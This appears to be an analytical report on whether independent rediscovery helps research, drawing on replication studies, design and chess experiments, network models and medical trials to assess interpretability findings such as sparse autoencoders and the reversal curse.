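The second report multiplies the odds by only 1.5 instead of 4. A third team with the same tie to the first would bring the odds to 9 to 1, while three independent reports would give 64 to 1. Even a weak tie lowers the odds. If the second team shares the first one's outcome one time in ten, two reports give about 12 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

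A team that knows the earlier result may recheck its code only when its own answer disagrees, which biases it toward agreement. Not knowing the result removes this bias, but a shared dataset or assumption still biases teams toward the same answer, even if they have never heard of each other. An informed team can avoid this second problem by reading what the first team did and choosing different data and a different method.

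### Multiple discoveries in the history of science

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) called such cases "multiples" and gave several reasons to study them, including that they confirm the discovery. He added that scientists have sometimes reached the same errors independently too.

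His explanation of why multiples happen makes them weaker evidence. He argued that scientists who live far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, which lead them to the same problems once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. If so, they may also share the mistakes of their time. For example, two chemists who have never met can rely on the same wrong atomic weight.

Merton also pointed out that people usually know which scientists made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the problem without success. For claims of fact, missing failures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that ten independent teams look for an effect, two report it, and the other eight find nothing and publish nothing. Readers who see only the two reports calculate odds of 16 to 1 in favour. But each failure divides the odds by 4, just as each success multiplies them by 4, so the full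 record gives

*4² × (1/4)⁸ = 1/4096*

That is 4,096 to 1 against.

The theory of multiples was itself proposed independently several times. Merton's partial list of its proponents included Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, and he considered the hypothesis confirmed by its own history. He also complained that each new author repeated the idea and hardly anyone developed it. Independent repetition had made the idea more credible but had not improved it, and authors who knew the earlier work could have built on it.

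In 1961 Merton had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person is known to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. A list of examples can't establish so general a claim, because it shows only that multiples are possible, as Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*

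*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) is a larger test, covering more than 40 million journal articles. It counts papers as multiples if they independently displace the same older reference, so that later researchers cite the new paper instead of the old one. By this measure, breakthroughs typically come as multiples. But two papers can displace the same reference while making contradictory claims, so the result is better evidence that many people work on the same problems than that they reach the same answers.

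### Do claims from separate teams hold up better?

Testing whether independent reports are more reliable requires many claims and a separate way to check them. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, found both in toxicology. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene in human tissue, and compared them with results from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on human cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the combined LINCS L1000 result had the same direction. Since there are only two directions, about half the claims would match by chance.

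Overall, 55.6% matched, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Danchev and colleagues also looked only at effects that were consistent across different cells, doses and durations in the robotic experiments. Among these, claims that mostly rested on a single paper matched 19% more often than chance, and claims in the best-supported group, with about seven papers each, matched 45.5% more often than chance.

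To study independence, they took the 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the robot data. For every pair of papers on a claim, they measured the overlap in authors by dividing the number of shared authors by the total number of distinct authors. If two papers have four authors each and two in common, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The claim's independence score was one minus the average overlap. They did the same for methods and references.

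| Measure | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different authors | 6.31 | 4.07 to 9.79 |
| Different methods | 6.30 | 3.44 to 11.53 |
| Different references | 5.53 | 2.58 to 11.84 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

Each odds ratio compares the highest score in the sample with the lowest. For example, if the claims with the most author overlap had a 50% chance of replicating, an odds ratio of 6.31 would mean that those with the least overlap had an 86% chance. Centralisation, which is high when a few people write most of the papers on a claim, made replication less likely.

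Pairs of papers that shared an author disagreed about the direction of an effect 1.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for pairs with no author in common. Although close collaborators' claims were more consistent with each other, they were less likely to hold up, as one would expect if their outcomes were partly shared.

The study provides less evidence about the effect of not knowing earlier work. Its closest measure is overlap in references, but a team can cite the paper it is checking and share few other references with it. When Danchev and colleagues put all the factors into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others. The data are also observational, and toxicology differs in many ways from research on neural networks. The data support having separate groups and varied methods, which researchers who know the earlier work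 can also provide.

By this standard, agreement within the alignment community is somewhat weaker confirmation. Cunningham's and Bricken's teams published similar results on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other in 2023, but both teams had links to Sharkey and used essentially the same method.

### Two algorithms and one benchmark

A better test of sparse autoencoders came from an algorithm that works quite differently. Valentin and colleagues adapted the classical K-SVD algorithm. Their version, DB-KSVD, stores dot products that the original kept recalculating and updates many directions in parallel. It learned 4,096 directions from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B in about eight minutes. They estimated that a standard version would have needed more than 30 days.

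They compared DB-KSVD with existing autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The tests cover how well the rebuilt activations preserve the model's predictions, how easily another model can describe the directions, and how well a few directions can classify text. They also cover feature absorption, the removal of misleading correlations, and whether changing one attribute of something leaves its others intact. Except on ease of description, DB-KSVD beat the earliest kind of autoencoder on nearly every measure and roughly matched the newer kinds.

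Valentin and colleagues concluded that autoencoders do find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem, and that both methods may be close to the best possible at this size. The argument is reasonable but limited. A one-pass encoder trained by gradient descent and a step-by-step search are unlikely to fail in the same way, so if the autoencoder's shortcuts had made its solutions much worse, the slower search should have done better.

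But equal scores show only that neither method is far ahead of the other. Two students who both get 60% on an exam haven't shown that 60% is the highest possible mark. Nelson's five-round encoder has a lower error, which is direct evidence of room for improvement.

Valentin and colleagues' own experiments on images suggest the same conclusion. They used two sizes of the vision model DINOv2 and encoded the images with matching pursuit for both methods, so only the dictionaries differed. Each cell in the table lists the autoencoder's result first and DB-KSVD's second, with 32 directions active at a time.

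| Model | Variance explained | Classification with one direction | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (384 dimensions) | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.723 / 0.817 |
| DINOv2-B (768 dimensions) | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.797 / 0.802 |

The autoencoder was clearly worse at rebuilding the smaller model's activations. With 64 active directions, it left 13.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5.8% for DB-KSVD. DB-KSVD had an advantage because it allows negative strengths, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with the view that autoencoders generally come close to the best solution. Valentin and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may struggle when there are fewer dimensions.

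The agreement is almost no evidence on whether dictionary learning is the right way to describe a network. Both methods assume that every activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, and both will return a dictionary whether or not that is true. If the two methods would get similar scores either way, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is close to 1, and the agreement barely changes the odds that the assumption is true. The shared benchmark also links the two results. One of its six measures is ease of description, and Heap's team had shown that autoencoders can do well on such measures even on an untrained network.

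Comparing the directions themselves would reveal more than comparing scores. Paulo and Belrose's repeated runs showed that two dictionaries trained on the same activations can have little in common. In 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 4,096 random directions would usually have a dot product below 0.1 with a given direction. If K-SVD and an autoencoder had found pairs of directions with dot products near 1, the match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. It would be good evidence that the directions reflect structure in the activations, but not that the model uses them.

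Valentin and colleagues knew the research on autoencoders well, and even borrowed one of its designs to improve their own algorithm, so none of the support that their experiment does provide came from ignorance. They chose K-SVD because it was different. Researchers who don't know the earlier method can only get that advantage by luck.

### The reversal curse

In September 2023 two groups reported the same failure of language models within a few days of each other, and there is good evidence that neither took it from the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), the group from the alignment community, found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't learn that "B is A".

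They made up facts about people who don't exist, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and wrote 30 versions of each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, which means training an existing model a little further. In some facts the name always came first, and in others the description did. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions as follows:

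| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model trained on sentences that put the director's name before the film gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one when asked who had directed the film. More varied examples, larger models and different training settings didn't help. The models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so the problem was in what they learned from training. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

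Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same failure in *Physics of Language Models* while studying how models use the knowledge they store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and other details. When the text was varied enough, the models could answer direct questions about these people with more than 96% accuracy. But when the models were given the details and asked for the name, accuracy was close to zero, regardless of model size or training method. The only remedy was to also include the facts in reverse order in the training text.

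The dates support independent discovery. Allen-Zhu and Li's first version circulated inside Meta on 18 September, before Berglund and colleagues published on 21 September, and it became public on 25 September. Each paper describes the other as concurrent. Two of Berglund's co-authors, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, had come across the effect during an earlier project. Independent discovery is much better documented here than in the cases on Casper's list.

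The two experiments also had different weaknesses. Light fine-tuning of GPT-3 on a few dozen facts may not resemble the way models normally learn, but Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on their facts from the start. Those models were small and trained only on artificial text, whereas GPT-3 was large and trained on much of the internet. A single flaw in the data or the code is unlikely to explain both results.

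A third result had come out in August. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated how much each training text contributes to a model's answer. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. The method relies on a chain of approximations, so its weaknesses differ from those of the other methods. It adds less as an independent report, because Berglund and colleagues knew of it when they wrote and thanked Roger Grosse for his comments. Meng's team had also noticed that editing a fact in one direction didn't change it in the other.

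All these researchers studied models trained to predict the next word. Berglund and colleagues suggested this might be the cause, because learning to predict B from A never requires the model to predict A from B. They left open whether other kinds of model would have the same problem. Two months later, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. The agreement between the first two groups was therefore good evidence about next-word models, but couldn't show how far the finding extended beyond them.

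Researchers who had read the first paper could have run the second experiment. Knowing the expected answer would have been a small risk in this case, since an accuracy near zero leaves little room for wishful interpretation. But the lack of contact did provide a check within days, without anyone having to be persuaded to make it. This was useful because researchers get little credit for repeating published work. In the toxicology data, 89% of the claims had support from only one paper.

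The two lines of research soon joined. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues adopted the other group's name for the problem. They trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping the names of people and things intact, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Researchers were still looking for remedies two years later, as in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026).

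### Task vectors and function vectors

Another pair of papers, from October 2023, shows how much separate groups can have in common. Both are about how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow" without being told to name colours.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, recorded the activation at the last arrow, using an unrelated word such as "Plum" in place of "Corn". They then ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the recorded one. Across 18 tasks, several models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, compared with 10–20% without the replacement. The recorded activation also tended to override the prompt. When the examples in the prompt showed the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted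 activation came from a task of capitalizing letters, the model wrote the capital 77% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry information about the task. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they chose the ten most important heads, averaged each head's output over many prompts and summed the averages. Adding the resulting vector to the activations raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples. They wrote that Hendel's group had independently observed a "cousin" of their result. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also credits both groups with a concurrent discovery.

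These two experiments are less independent than those on the reversal curse. Both groups moved activations between prompts, both used GPT-J, and their tasks overlapped heavily, including antonyms and capital cities. If moving activations can give a misleading picture of how models do simple one-word tasks, it would have misled both groups. Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that harder tasks might not reduce to a single vector.

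It is also unclear how much the two groups' findings overlap. Hendel's group replaced a whole activation, while Todd's group added up the outputs of a few heads. When Todd's group tried adding an average of whole activations in GPT-J, accuracy without examples reached only 9.5%. They added the activation at a fixed layer, while Hendel's group replaced it at the layer that worked best, which may explain much of the difference. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) later found that the two methods extract similar kinds of task representation, but its attempts to use function vectors on Gemma 3 models failed. So the two groups share the broad finding that a single vector can carry a simple task from one prompt to another.

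Researchers who knew of the earlier work have since reduced the dependence on patching. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without patching, by how far their output on a task differs from what they would normally produce, and builds function vectors from them. Testing the vectors still means inserting them into another prompt, so some dependence remains.

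Research on whether models learn from examples by a form of gradient descent has a more serious version of this problem. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites three groups whose experiments suggest they do, but all three trained their transformers on random linear regression problems. Hendel and colleagues pointed out that such work assumes a known set of parameters for gradient descent to adjust, and that nobody knew what those would be in a large language model. The three results support one another about transformers trained on linear regression, but together they are little better than a single result as evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

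## Freedom from a field's assumptions

When two teams that haven't read each other's work reach the same answer, their agreement helps confirm it. The third benefit claimed for rediscovery is that people who haven't read a field's literature may reach a different answer, because they don't know what the field considers impossible.

Students who learn a field from its papers absorb its prejudices along with its results, and they have no time to check which is which. Some of the methods that experts call hopeless failed only because the computers of the day were too slow. Someone who starts from the problem alone will mostly repeat known results and known mistakes, but will occasionally try something the experts had ruled out, and one success may outweigh many wasted attempts. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wrote in 1962 that the people who make fundamental inventions are almost always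 "very young or very new to the field". One commenter under Casper's post described a fresh start as a way to remove bias across a whole society. That is the right level to judge it at, because most of the people who start afresh will be worse off for it.

On this view, rediscovery is a by-product of newcomers working without the field's assumptions. Nobody gains when a newcomer reaches an old result again, but a field that wants the occasional newcomer to reach a different result has to accept that others will repeat old ones.

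### Designers who see an example first

David Jansson and Steven Smith ran the classic experiments on this in 1991. They asked engineering students to sketch ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that doesn't spill. Some students also received a picture of an existing solution to which Jansson and Smith had added deliberate faults, such as features that contradicted the brief. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso recount in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (2017) that the students who saw the picture tended to repeat its key features, including the faults, even when told to avoid them. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. The experiments were small (one had 31 students, 16 of whom saw the example), but Jansson and Smith also found the effect in 13 professional engineers.

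*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and confirmed that people who see examples produce fewer kinds of ideas, and more ideas related to the examples. But their ideas were also more novel, so reading may help when the aim is one unusual idea that works rather than a long list.

Part of the loss of variety may also come from how researchers count ideas. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, point out that examples often show common solutions that people would have thought of anyway. Suppose a designer can think of eight kinds of coffee cup, three of them obvious. If she sees those three as examples, she may add only the other five, and a researcher who counts her ideas will conclude that the examples made her less creative, although she now knows all eight. A designer who saw no examples gets credit for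 eight, although three are rediscoveries. The counting method can't explain why people copy faults they have been told to avoid, so some fixation remains.

The details suggest that more reading is often the remedy. Perttula and Liikkanen review experiments in which designers became fixated only on examples built on principles from their own training. They argue that if one example gives people too narrow a view of the problem, showing them two or more very different ones should prevent it. Other researchers found that people copied less when the examples stayed in front of them, presumably because they could see which of their ideas were borrowed.

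### Chess experts and the familiar mate

Chess provides a better test of whether expertise itself makes people blind, but psychologists already had evidence from amateurs. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, which could all be solved by the same long method. When he then gave them a puzzle that needed a simpler method, 64% failed. In a later control group that had skipped the practice, only 5% failed.

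But solving five puzzles doesn't make anyone an expert. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave 34 strong chess players a position with two winning lines. The smothered mate, a famous sequence that every young player learns, took five moves. The other line was less familiar and took three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only the three-move win worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

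| Players | Average rating | Found the short win when the famous one was available | Found it when the famous one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not in the main test | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not in the main test | 13% |
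| Class C (average players) | 1506 | not in the main test | 0% |

The effect on ordinary experts was large. Candidate masters, who would normally beat an average player easily, did no better with the famous mate on the board than average players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other experts, who predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the short one, but none did.

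The same table is also evidence against the idea that ignorance helps. If knowing less protected people, success should have risen again among the weaker players, but the average players couldn't find the short win even with nothing to distract them. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the original position to several players below candidate master, and all of them failed. The players who escaped the trap were the grandmasters, who knew the most. They too saw the smothered mate first, but found the better line about seven seconds later.

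The other players spent about as long looking and believed they were looking properly. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, use recordings of eye movements to explain what went wrong. They report that a player's first idea keeps drawing attention to the squares that matter for it, even while the player thinks they are searching for alternatives. But Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that all 17 experts and most of the 17 novices they tested avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. A known method is therefore more dangerous when it works tolerably well than when it fails outright, because experts tend to notice outright failure.

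### Outsiders who enter a field

Chess problems have known answers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides evidence from real science by examining what happens when a field loses its leading figure. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. It identifies 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked, each made up of papers similar in content to one of the scientist's own, and compares them with 31,142 subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

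After a scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, newcomers had made up for the whole decline. Judged by citations, their papers were also unusually good. The number among the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central topics, but the growth came only from papers that cited no work from the subfield. The number of those papers rose by about 14%.

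This is the strongest evidence for the benefit of outsiders, but it isn't good evidence for not reading. The dead scientists' papers were as easy to find after their deaths as before, but the scientists were no longer there to defend them. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had blocked rivals through grants or journals (fewer than 1% of the stars sat on a federal grant-review panel) and think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. As the causal scrubbing case made clear, a paper's lack of citations to a subfield also doesn't show that its authors hadn't read any of it. The newcomers drew on a different body of research, so they brought knowledge with them. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure, and machine learning differs from biomedicine in that a few companies own the largest models.

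Prize contests give similar evidence. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani analysed 166 problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where anyone can try to solve an industrial research problem for money. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and judges didn't know who had submitted what. Scientists were more likely to win the further a problem lay from their own field. Some of this is selection, since people seldom enter a contest outside their field unless they think they have something to offer. In an earlier paper on the same contests, Lakhani and other colleagues reported that nearly three quarters of the winners had based their entry at least partly on an existing solution. This informed reuse across fields worked because the winners had read something the company's own chemists had not.

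### When it helps not to hear

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in papers published in 2007 and 2010, developed a mathematical model of how a whole community can gain from poor communication. Researchers in the model choose between an established method that everyone knows succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds either slightly more or slightly less often. In every round, each researcher uses the method they currently think is better, tells their contacts the result, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. If everyone comes to think the new method is worse, they all stop using it and produce no more evidence about it.

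Suppose that the new method really succeeds 55% of the time, and that the researchers consider only two possibilities, 55% and 45%. After *k* successes in *n* tests, they should multiply the odds in its favour by

*(0.55/0.45)²ᵏ⁻ⁿ*

Six researchers each start out 60% confident in the new method, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and each test it ten times. Five of them get five successes and the sixth gets three. If they all see each other's results, they have 28 successes in 60 tests. That is four more failures than successes, which lowers the odds to 0.67 to 1 and leaves all six only 40% confident. They abandon the new method for good, even though it is the better one. First-round results at least this bad would happen about 12% of the time.

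If the same six are in a ring, each hears only from two neighbours. The unlucky researcher and her neighbours see 13 successes in 30 tests, which again gives an exponent of −4, so these three give up. The other three see 15 in 30, stay at 60% and carry on. Since the method is better, their later results will probably bring the others back to it. Zollman found that in such models, sparse networks settled on the better method more often than fully connected ones but took longer.

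His main historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach biopsies, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria might be the cause. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that they were. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, someone might have kept looking. But Warren had seen the bacteria under his microscope, and Marshall then searched the old literature and found that others had seen them too, so the two didn't succeed through ignorance of earlier work.

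The result also depends heavily on the numbers used in the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, varies them and finds that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, few tests and methods of nearly equal quality. Otherwise full sharing is about as reliable and much faster. In the example above, if each of the six researchers runs 100 tests instead of ten, the chance that full sharing makes them all give up after the first round drops from 12% to about 0.5%.

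Even in hard cases, a field can keep pursuing several approaches without relying on ignorance. Zollman showed that strong initial opinions can have the same effect, because stubborn researchers go on testing a method after a few bad results. (Combined with poor communication, though, stubbornness can keep people from ever agreeing.) A funder who pays two groups to pursue different methods would also keep both approaches going, and both groups could read whatever they liked.

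Alignment researchers were also isolated in the wrong way to get this benefit. They were cut off from academics but in close touch with one another, so they resembled Zollman's fully connected network. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often sets the agenda for the community, and they list eleven follow-ups on sparse autoencoders from 2024 alone. On Zollman's model, Casper was right to want wider reading, because people who all read the same few posts will tend to give up on the same ideas at the same time.

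### The break with saliency maps

The most promising example of a dropped assumption in alignment research is Olah's break with saliency maps. He stopped assuming that one explains a classifier by showing which pixels mattered to its answer, and this led to circuits, superposition and much of the work that followed.

Insiders in computer vision did hold it, and it was partly false. One of the known faults is easy to demonstrate. Take a model that multiplies each pixel *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results. A common kind of saliency map gives each pixel the score

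*sᵢ = wᵢxᵢ*

Suppose every image is now stored with 1 added to each pixel, and the model subtracts the resulting surplus from its total. The output for every picture stays the same, but the scores in the map change from *wᵢxᵢ* to *wᵢ(xᵢ + 1)*. A black pixel with *xᵢ* = 0 and *wᵢ* = 2 used to score 0 and now scores 2. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated this problem in real image classifiers, and others showed that tiny changes to an image could rearrange the map without altering the model's answer.

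However, these critics were insiders, and their papers appeared between 2016 and 2020, mostly before Olah named his alternative. Olah knew the methods too. In 2018 he had co-written an article that combined attribution, the broader family that includes saliency maps, with pictures of what individual neurons respond to. As in the chess position where the familiar move is a blunder, people who knew the method well could see that it was failing. Olah's break with saliency maps was valuable, and it depended on knowing the literature.

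When the group moved to language models in 2021, there was much less in the existing research to reject. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps from vision, and mostly used the same kinds of methods as mechanistic interpretability researchers do today. They had also argued about whether to look for simple features or complex subnetworks. Newcomers who hadn't read their work repeated those debates without the benefit of the earlier arguments, and their unfamiliarity with the field didn't free them from any assumption.

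Induction heads are the best candidate for an exception. NLP researchers often looked for where a model represents grammar, which has little to do with repeated patterns, and they usually studied attention heads one at a time. A linguist might well have been slower to look for a pair of heads that continues a pattern. But studying single heads was at most a habit, and no one in NLP had argued against looking at pairs. Like the winners on InnoCentive, the newcomers also brought knowledge from elsewhere. They had spent years tracing circuits in vision models, which gave them a reason to look at connections between heads.

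The rejection of saliency went too far in discarding gradients, which later came back in attribution patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the community has given up its early aim of separating itself from saliency methods, and relevance patching uses rules from one of them. The older research had erred by trusting pixel maps without checking them. Gradients were still useful once researchers could test the estimates by actually swapping activations. People who had skipped the saliency literature as discredited could not easily tell which parts of it were still useful.

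Researchers abandoned other assumptions in much the same way. Christiano's team dropped the hand-chosen features of earlier preference learning after studying the papers that used them. Bricken's team knew of stronger solvers for dictionary learning and deliberately chose a weaker one. The most recent example is Cammarata's claim, still disputed, that neurons are mostly readable after all. If he is right, he freed the field from a false assumption he had helped introduce, and he did so by going back to his own old example.

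### Trying first and reading afterwards

A student can accept all this without reading for a year before working with a model. The advice to start early, which Casper often heard and disliked, has respectable defenders. Nanda's 2025 guide for people entering mechanistic interpretability recommends spending no more than about a month on the basics, then doing small projects that last a few days each. Experiments on small models take little compute and give quick answers, so beginners can find out within hours that they have misunderstood something, which they might never notice while reading. This is a good argument about how people learn to do research, but it doesn't show that ignorance leads to better ideas. A beginner's practice project that repeats an old result does no harm unless someone publishes it as new.

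More experienced researchers can take a middle course, which the mathematician Richard Hamming recommended in a 1986 talk on how to do great research. He thought that people who read constantly come to think like everyone else, so he advised reading enough to find out what the problems are, then working out how one would solve a problem before looking at anyone else's answer.

Design experiments offer some direct support. In an earlier study that Perttula and Liikkanen describe, half the participants saw examples before they began and the other half saw them after twenty minutes of work. Those who saw them first covered significantly fewer kinds of solution. The counting problem applies here too, and twenty minutes of sketching is very different from a research project, but delaying the examples takes so little effort that even a small gain would justify it.

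The chess studies expose a weakness in Hamming's method. The first idea that came to mind blinded the players, and a researcher's own first idea can do this as easily as one from a paper. Someone who has spent six months on an approach may read the older literature only for signs that they were right. It is probably better to search after a few days, when the idea is written down but still easy to give up. The dated notes would also show afterwards who thought of what independently, which hardly anyone can establish for the cases on Casper's list.

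## The cost of duplicated work against the cost of searching

Reading the older literature takes time, whether someone does it at the start or after a few days of working on the problem, and it may turn up nothing useful. The risk of duplicating work is therefore a reason to search only if the duplication would waste more time than the search would take.

### Four costs

Rediscovery can do harm in four ways, and the evidence for them in alignment research is very uneven.

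- Researchers spend hours on something they could have read. Nobody seems to have measured this. Sharkey's estimate of the time his report saved concerns what one project gained, not what duplication wasted.
- Known corrections arrive late. Publication dates give rough figures here, from about three months for the random-probe baseline to about 18 for one repair to sparse autoencoders. They don't show how much worse the research was in the meantime.
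- Readers who know one vocabulary miss papers written in another. Casper said this had happened to him, which is testimony from one person.
- Credit goes to the wrong people. Anyone can check this by comparing reference lists, as with the guide that traced activation patching to Meng's team, but the effect on careers and funding is a matter of assertion.

### Trials after the answer was known

Medical researchers have better figures on duplicated work. Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart operations. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues combined the results of 64 trials, published between 1987 and 2002, in order of publication. The benefit was clear after the twelfth trial, in 1992. Another 52 followed, though some were probably under way by then. Patients in the control groups went without a drug that would have spared many of them a transfusion.

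The later teams had largely ignored the earlier ones. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, new reports cited at most 33% of the relevant earlier ones, and that share later fell to 10%. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, and none cited the systematic reviews of 1994 and 1997, which had already collected the evidence.

However, the later trials were redundant only on the question of bleeding. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, points out that a large trial later found about 50% more deaths with aprotinin than with alternative drugs, and the drug left the market. He reviewed 52 earlier studies and found that only seven of the genuine trials had listed mortality among their aims, and none was large enough to detect a difference in it. The largest study, with 1,784 patients, wasn't a proper randomised trial, and it appears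 to be the one that later teams were blamed for not citing. David Henry, whose review Rosén was criticising, replied that the pooled trials still showed no extra deaths compared with a placebo, but he accepted that small trials may have under-reported deaths. So researchers had repeatedly answered the question about bleeding but left the more important one about mortality open, and someone who read the earlier reports closely could have noticed this.

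Neglect of earlier trials was common, though aprotinin might be an extreme case. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011), Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman measured the share of relevant earlier trials cited in the reports of 1,523 trials from 227 meta-analyses. The median was 21%. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one. The median number cited was two, and it didn't rise as more trials became available, so reports tended to cite a smaller share of the evidence as it accumulated.

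Robinson and Goodman couldn't establish why the trials weren't cited, and some teams may have used them when planning their own. The causal scrubbing case raised the same difficulty. Citation habits have also improved. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that 35.5% of trials in 2007 and 2008 cited an earlier systematic review, compared with 71.8% since 2020. Citing a review is an easier standard to meet than citing the earlier trials individually, since one review can cover dozens of them.

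### What carries over to machine learning

The ethical argument mostly doesn't carry over to alignment research. An interpretability experiment may take a few days on rented processors, and repeating it harms no patient. Repeats are also seldom exact, because a finding about GPT-2 may need checking on a new model. A late correction could matter more once a company relies on the method to monitor a product, but most of the disputed methods were research tools when people first criticized them.

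The habit of citing only a couple of earlier papers, however many exist, probably carries over to alignment research, and it would do more damage in a field whose literature grows quickly. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for interpretability papers, but it would be fairly easy to take a survey's list of papers on probing or steering and check which of them each later paper cites.

Of these lessons, the one about mortality applies best to alignment research. Whether an experiment is redundant depends on which question the earlier ones answered. For example, testing whether autoencoder features help people detect harmful intent isn't redundant just because several papers have shown that autoencoders reconstruct activations accurately.

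### When a search pays

A simple rule makes the trade-off easier to see. It is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the result already exists, *q* the chance that a search would find it if it does, *d* the hours that finding it would save, *b* the value of doing the work unaided, also in hours, and *s* the hours of searching. It is worth searching first if

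*p × q × (d − b) > s*

Suppose that *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.6, *d* = 400 and *s* = 20. If the practice and the independent check are worth 150 hours, the expected saving from searching is 0.18 × 250 = 45 hours, well above the 20 hours the search takes. If they are worth 300 hours, the expected saving is 0.18 × 100 = 18 hours, slightly less than the search takes. The break-even point is about 289 hours, so skipping the search is better only if the practice and the check are worth more than about 72% of the 400-hour project.

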